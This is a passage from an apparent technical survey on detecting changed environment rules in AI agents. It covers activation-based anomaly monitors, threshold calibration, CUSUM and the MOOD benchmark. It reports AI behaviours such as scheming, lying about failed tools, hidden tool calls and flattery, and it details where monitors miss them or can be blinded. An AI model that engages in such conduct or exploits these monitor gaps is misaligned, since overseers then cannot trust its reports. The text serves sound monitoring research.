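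The opposite error, false positives, is common in SILENT-Bench. The rules never changed in the 165 earlier runs, but at its usual threshold the activation distance flagged 56% of failures and 10% of successes. Since 87% of those runs failed, it flagged about half of all runs. As an alarm for changed rules, it would therefore have a false-positive rate of about 50%, not the 10% measured on successful runs.

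A developer who wants to detect changed rules should therefore count every run under the old rules as normal, including the failures. Adding failures only to the reference set may not be enough. When Naagarajan and Streif made failed runs 30% of that set, the AUROC for detecting failure rose only from 0.842 to 0.849. They explain that most steps of a failed run look normal, so the mean and standard deviation hardly change. The developer would also have to include failed runs, in their usual proportion, when setting the threshold.

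The tasks of Singh and colleagues would suit a direct test, because a model with public weights, such as GPT-OSS-120B, could attempt each task in both environments while a monitor recorded its activations. However, their alterations are in place from the start of a run, so the agent can judge what the environment should do only from its training. If the rules changed partway through, the new results would also contradict what the agent had read earlier in the transcript, and a researcher could compare each score with the score at the same step of an otherwise identical run without the change.

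## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

An anomaly score triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold that the developer chooses. Because runs with shifted or inconsistent inputs are probably rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

### From a quantile to a threshold

The usual method needs only normal data. The developer collects scores from normal runs that were not used to fit the detector, sorts them and sets the threshold at the quantile that matches the target false-positive rate. With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.

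With few scores, the estimated quantile is unreliable. Seligmann and colleagues had 20 normal runs for each robot task. If a developer uses the highest of 20 scores as the threshold, the false-positive rate averages 1 in 21 across possible sets of 20 runs, but about 12% of those sets ($0.9^{20}$) would give a rate above 10%.

More data doesn't help if normal operation changes. If normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 2.33. If users then bring slightly different tasks that raise the mean by half a standard deviation, 3.4% of normal cases exceed the threshold, and 9.2% do if the mean rises by a full standard deviation. The developer can recalibrate on recent scores, but if the rules have changed in the meantime, the new threshold will be set as if that change were normal.

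Setting the threshold at the highest score in a large normal sample avoids most false alarms, but it can make the monitor very slow. For example, Mittag and colleagues measured delays of hundreds of steps on the moon lander.

### Conformal thresholds

With conformal prediction, the developer can choose a quantile that keeps the false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The chi-square cutoff for the Atari agents, by contrast, required Gaussian activations. The developer sorts the $n$ calibration scores in ascending order and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. For $n=99$ and $\alpha=5\%$, this is position 95. The score of a new normal input is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places among the 99 calibration scores, and only five of those places are above the threshold.

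The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new scores would be equally likely in any order. Steps within a run violate this assumption because neighbouring steps resemble each other and later steps may have higher scores. A developer can avoid this by using one score per run, such as the maximum, but 99 calibration scores then require 99 complete runs. A new mix of tasks breaks the assumption whether the scores are per step or per run.

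*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a conformal threshold to detect changes in an environment's rules. Five networks each learn to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Transitions that were rare in training should produce large reconstruction errors. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors reach a threshold set from errors in the training environment.

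The paper claims to guarantee the detection rate rather than the false-positive rate, which is odd because normal errors contain no information about how large the errors will be after a change. The published algorithm sets the threshold at the $\delta$ quantile of the normal errors and is claimed to detect a share $1-\delta$ of the changed transitions. With $\delta=5\%$, only the smallest 5% of normal errors fall below the threshold, so a single network will flag 95% of normal transitions. It will also flag at least 95% of changed transitions if their errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, but a detector no better than chance could meet that guarantee.

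Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use five networks to reduce false positives. If the networks' errors were independent, all five would reach the threshold on 77% of normal transitions ($0.95^5$), but the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 77%.

The detector works better than this guarantee suggests. When physical parameters such as gravity or mass were altered, its AUROC ranged from 0.696 to 0.860 across four simulated environments. The paper doesn't report the false-positive rate at any guaranteed detection rate. Larger ensembles slowed the detector down, and comparing states two steps apart instead of one made detection more accurate but later.

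### Rare changes and long runs

Even an accurate threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and the rules change in 1% of them. A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate catches 8 of the 10 changed runs and flags 99 of the 990 normal ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 8 out of 107, or 7.5%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs are changed, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

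$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Catching all ten changed runs would raise the precision only to 9.2%. To make half the alarms correct at 80% detection, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.8%. Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service monitor also has low precision, about 5% if 1% of runs fail.

A false-positive rate per step is harder to live with than the same rate per run. At 1% per step, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 independent steps is

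$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%.$$

About 628 of the 990 normal runs would then raise an alarm. Even if the monitor caught every changed run, its precision would be under 2%. To keep false alarms to 10% of runs, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.1%. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same calculation for monitors that check a language model's answer as it appears. For texts of about 120 tokens, a false-positive rate of 1% per text requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

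Correlation between steps lowers the probability that a run has at least one false alarm. If scores came in blocks of ten equal values, a run of 100 steps would have ten independent chances of a false alarm, and this probability would be 9.6%. If all 100 steps had the same score, it would be 1%. The average number of flagged steps is one per run in every case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs. In one of Itkin's detectors, neighbouring scores on clean text had a correlation of 0.94.

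Since the strength of the correlation is usually unknown, counting alarms on whole normal runs is safer than calculating the rate from single steps. Those runs should be about as long as the ones in deployment, because longer runs produce more false alarms.

### The MOOD benchmark

There are few measured false-positive rates for activation monitors on language models. One source is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues published in May 2026 in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. It tests whether a monitor can flag harmful conversations of a kind its developers did not foresee.

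Such a test is hard to run on existing safety classifiers because their training data already cover most known kinds of harm. The team therefore trained its own classifiers on 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe, and excluded seven kinds of failure from this set. It then used a language model to check a sample of the training conversations for any remaining examples of these failures. The model found apparent matches in at most 7.8% of the sample for each excluded kind, and the team attributes most of these to errors by the model.

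The Mahalanobis detector uses the classifier's own activations. It fits one Gaussian to the last layer at the last token of safe training conversations. The monitor then adds a multiple of the distance to the classifier's score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{classifier}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The threshold lets through 99% of 2,160 familiar safe test conversations, so about 22 raise a false alarm. The table gives the recall (detection rate) at that threshold for a classifier based on Gemma 2 9B.

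| Conversations | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe kind | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
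| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper reports this as a rise from 39% to 45%, an average that includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the classifier already handled well. Over the seven unforeseen kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with the distance and to 39.2% with both detectors.

The benefit depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. An appendix gives the average recall at three false-positive rates. For the combined monitors, its values at the 1% rate are slightly lower than those in the main table.

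| False-positive rate | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 56.3% |

At a 0.5% false-positive rate, the distance adds hardly any recall, but at 1% it adds about as much as the classifier alone would gain from doubling that rate. Monitoring for rare changes requires a strict threshold, where the distance helps least.

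Tool calls are the part of MOOD closest to a changed environment. Feng and colleagues open their paper with a diagram in which a function call fails and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. The safety classifier misses this, but the OOD detector flags the conversation. In the benchmark, though, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance caught only 2.7% of conversations of this kind, while flagging conversations at random would catch 1%. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. The same combination caught 1.3% with Gemma 2 27B and 3.6% with Qwen2.5-32B.

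Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity averages over the whole conversation, which dilutes the few unusual tokens. They also suggest that a network's activations may not distinguish cases whose differences didn't matter in training. If tools never failed in the training environment, training would do little to make a classifier represent failure separately.

Training on labelled examples of a related failure helped much more. When the team added the hidden tool calls to the classifier's training data, recall on lies about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. A developer who can guess roughly what might change should therefore simulate that change and train the classifier on the simulated examples.

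### Harmless novelty

The 1% false-positive rate in MOOD applies to familiar safe conversations. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance, 98.4%. The classifier with the Mahalanobis distance also missed almost every lie about a failed tool.

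The team then added just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set. The false-positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, which is still more than seven times the nominal rate, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The unchanged recall doesn't show that the repair is safe, because none of the harmful test sets is in Swahili. The added cases can inflate the variance, just as a faulty reading does. For example, if 1,000 reference activations have mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction, adding 20 harmless ones at 30 raises the mean to 0.6 and the variance to about 18.3. Along this direction, the squared distance of the next harmless case at 30 falls from 900 to 47, as intended. But the squared distance of a harmful case at 10 also falls, from 100 to 4.8. For a case at −10 it falls from 100 to 6.1, even though the developer added cases only on the positive side.

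Fitting a separate Gaussian to the new cases, as Lee and colleagues do for each class, would reduce the problem. The detector would still miss harmful cases close to 30, and the safety classifier would have to catch them.

Changed rules also make it harder to repair the reference set, because someone has to decide which novelties are harmless. When the "delete" tool starts archiving files, the first flagged run may end well and look fine to a reviewer. If the reviewer adds it to the reference set, later runs with the same change will resemble it and may raise no alarm. Reviewers would need to check what the tool did as well as whether the run went well.

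### Accumulating evidence with a cumulative sum

A developer can also cut false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Let $x_t$ be an anomaly score scaled so that normal steps have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As before, the cumulative sum is $S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\kappa)$, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $\kappa$ to half the shift that the monitor should detect, with 0.5 as a common default. The reason is that, if a change raises the mean of a bell curve from 0 to 1, the log ratio of the score's probability densities after and before the change is

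$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=x-\tfrac12 .$$

With $\kappa=0.5$, each step therefore adds its evidence for a change, which may be negative. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero stops a long normal period from building up a large negative total that would delay the alarm.

In the following invented run, the rules change at step 6 and the threshold is 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
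|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $x_t$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes at step 11, the sixth step under the new rules. No single score reached 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate per step.

A higher $h$ makes false alarms rarer but delays the true alarm. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives the values below for a lasting shift of one standard deviation. The last column shows the delay for a monitor that tests each step separately and has the same false alarm rate.

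| Threshold $h$ | Average steps between false alarms | 100-step runs with a false alarm | Average steps to detect the change | Same, judging single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 57% | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 340 | 26% | 8 | 25 |
| 5 | 940 | 10% | 10 | 52 |
| 7.4 | 10,500 | 1% | 15 | 320 |

Cutting false alarms from 10% of runs to 1% delays detection by only about five steps. According to a general law that Itkin cites, if false alarms are $\gamma$ steps apart on average, no detector can have an average delay much below $\ln\gamma/D$, where $D$ is the average evidence per changed step in nats. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms therefore adds about $\ln 10/D$ steps to the delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, $D=0.5$, so the added delay is about 4.6 steps.

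*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a cumulative sum to a language model's reasoning to decide when the model can stop. It cites a rule that setting the threshold to $h=\ln\gamma$ keeps false alarms at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average. For $h=5$, the rule guarantees an average of only 148 steps, compared with about 940 in the table. Both figures assume independent scores.

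An agent's scores are unlikely to be independent from step to step, and a cumulative sum is especially sensitive to this. If something harmless holds the score at 1 for ten steps, the sum rises by 5. Slow drift is worse. If normal scores rise by 0.01 per step as the transcript grows, their mean passes 0.5 after step 50, and the drift alone pushes the sum past 7.4 by step 88. A monitor for language agents would have to subtract the usual drift first. The detection delay also grows quickly if the shift is smaller than expected. With $h=7.4$, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 73 steps on average.

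Itkin's experiments show that a real detector can fall far short of the theory. The detectors use text statistics and word probabilities, not activations, to detect when a language model's answer starts to include claims its source doesn't support. Each detector raised a false alarm every 100 tokens on average, or about one per text.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the error (tokens) | Errors caught |
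|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on single tokens | 30.8 | 31% |
| Decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a cumulative sum | 11.5 | 24% |

The cumulative sum missed three quarters of the errors, although it appears to be the fastest method. When Itkin counted each missed error as a delay to the end of the text, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The recurrent network beat the linear classifier by 19 tokens. Accumulation accounted for about 4.5 of those tokens, and a better score for each token accounted for most of the rest. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens.

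Part of the shortfall is because this kind of cumulative sum detects a rise in the mean, but in Itkin's data the features' spread changed more than their mean. Itkin added up evidence from the covariance instead and caught 6.5 percentage points more errors than the best single-token classifier, at a similar delay.

### Repeating an action

All these methods rely on whatever evidence the agent happens to encounter. An agent can also test a suspicion by repeating the action that had a surprising result. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) adds this test to language agents that keep a memory of past states, actions and outcomes. It compares outcomes rather than activations, but an activation alarm could trigger the same test.

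After each action, GLOVE looks up earlier cases of the same action in a matching state. The new outcome counts as a surprise if it occurred in less than a set share of those cases. After a set number of surprises in a row for that state and action, the agent repeats the action several times and replaces the old records with the new results.

In the corridor, where "right" might slip to the left on 2% of moves, one move to the left proves little. If the agent chooses "right" twice more and moves left both times, the probability of three slips in a row is eight in a million. When an action always has the same outcome, a single repeat is enough to find the new one. Yin and Du also derive a number of repeats that is always sufficient to estimate the probabilities of $K$ possible outcomes:

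$$\alpha\ge\frac{2\,(K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted total error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it. For two outcomes, a total error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, this requires 220 repeats. Far fewer are needed to tell swapped controls from a rare slip, because the two explanations predict such different results.

Most of the overhead comes after a change. Yin and Du added GLOVE to an agent with a memory called MemoryBank and tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop whose page layout they changed twice. They ran 20 episodes in each phase.

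| Phase | Success without GLOVE | Success with GLOVE | Interactions without | Interactions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 85% | 100% | 116 | 118 |
| First change | 20% | 90% | 128 | 254 |
| Second change | 20% | 85% | 136 | 419 |

The agent made no test repeats before the first change, 86 after it and 151 after the second. Keeping the number this low depends on comparing only situations that are alike. When the matching rule ignored product attributes such as colour, the agent treated different situations as the same and detected false contradictions. It spent 38.8 steps per episode on checks, compared with 1.5 under a stricter rule, and its average reward fell from 0.683 to 0.408.

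Active tests can also reveal changes that a passive monitor would never encounter. In a grid world called FrozenLake, a first change put a hole in the agent's path and a second made the same move safe again. An agent that overwrote its memory with the latest outcome never tried that move again in 381 actions, so it could not discover the second change. It solved none of the 20 episodes after that change, while the agent with GLOVE solved 15. An agent that reset its memory after a Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative sum, also solved none.

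When an action is too expensive or dangerous to repeat, GLOVE stops using the contradicted memory and waits until a similar situation comes up. In FrozenLake, waiting delayed recovery by six episodes after one change and by nine after the other.

Repeating a call also fails if the agent looks at the wrong result. Calling the altered "delete" tool again produces the usual confirmation message. To detect the change, the agent would have to create a scratch file, delete it and look in the archive, which takes three harmless calls. Doing this after each of the 107 alarms in the example of 1,000 runs would take 321 calls. If these checks confirmed all 8 real changes and cleared 95% of the false alarms, about 5 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 7.5% to about 62%. But an activation score doesn't identify the altered tool or where its effects would show, so the agent or its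 developer must already suspect the right tool and know where to look.
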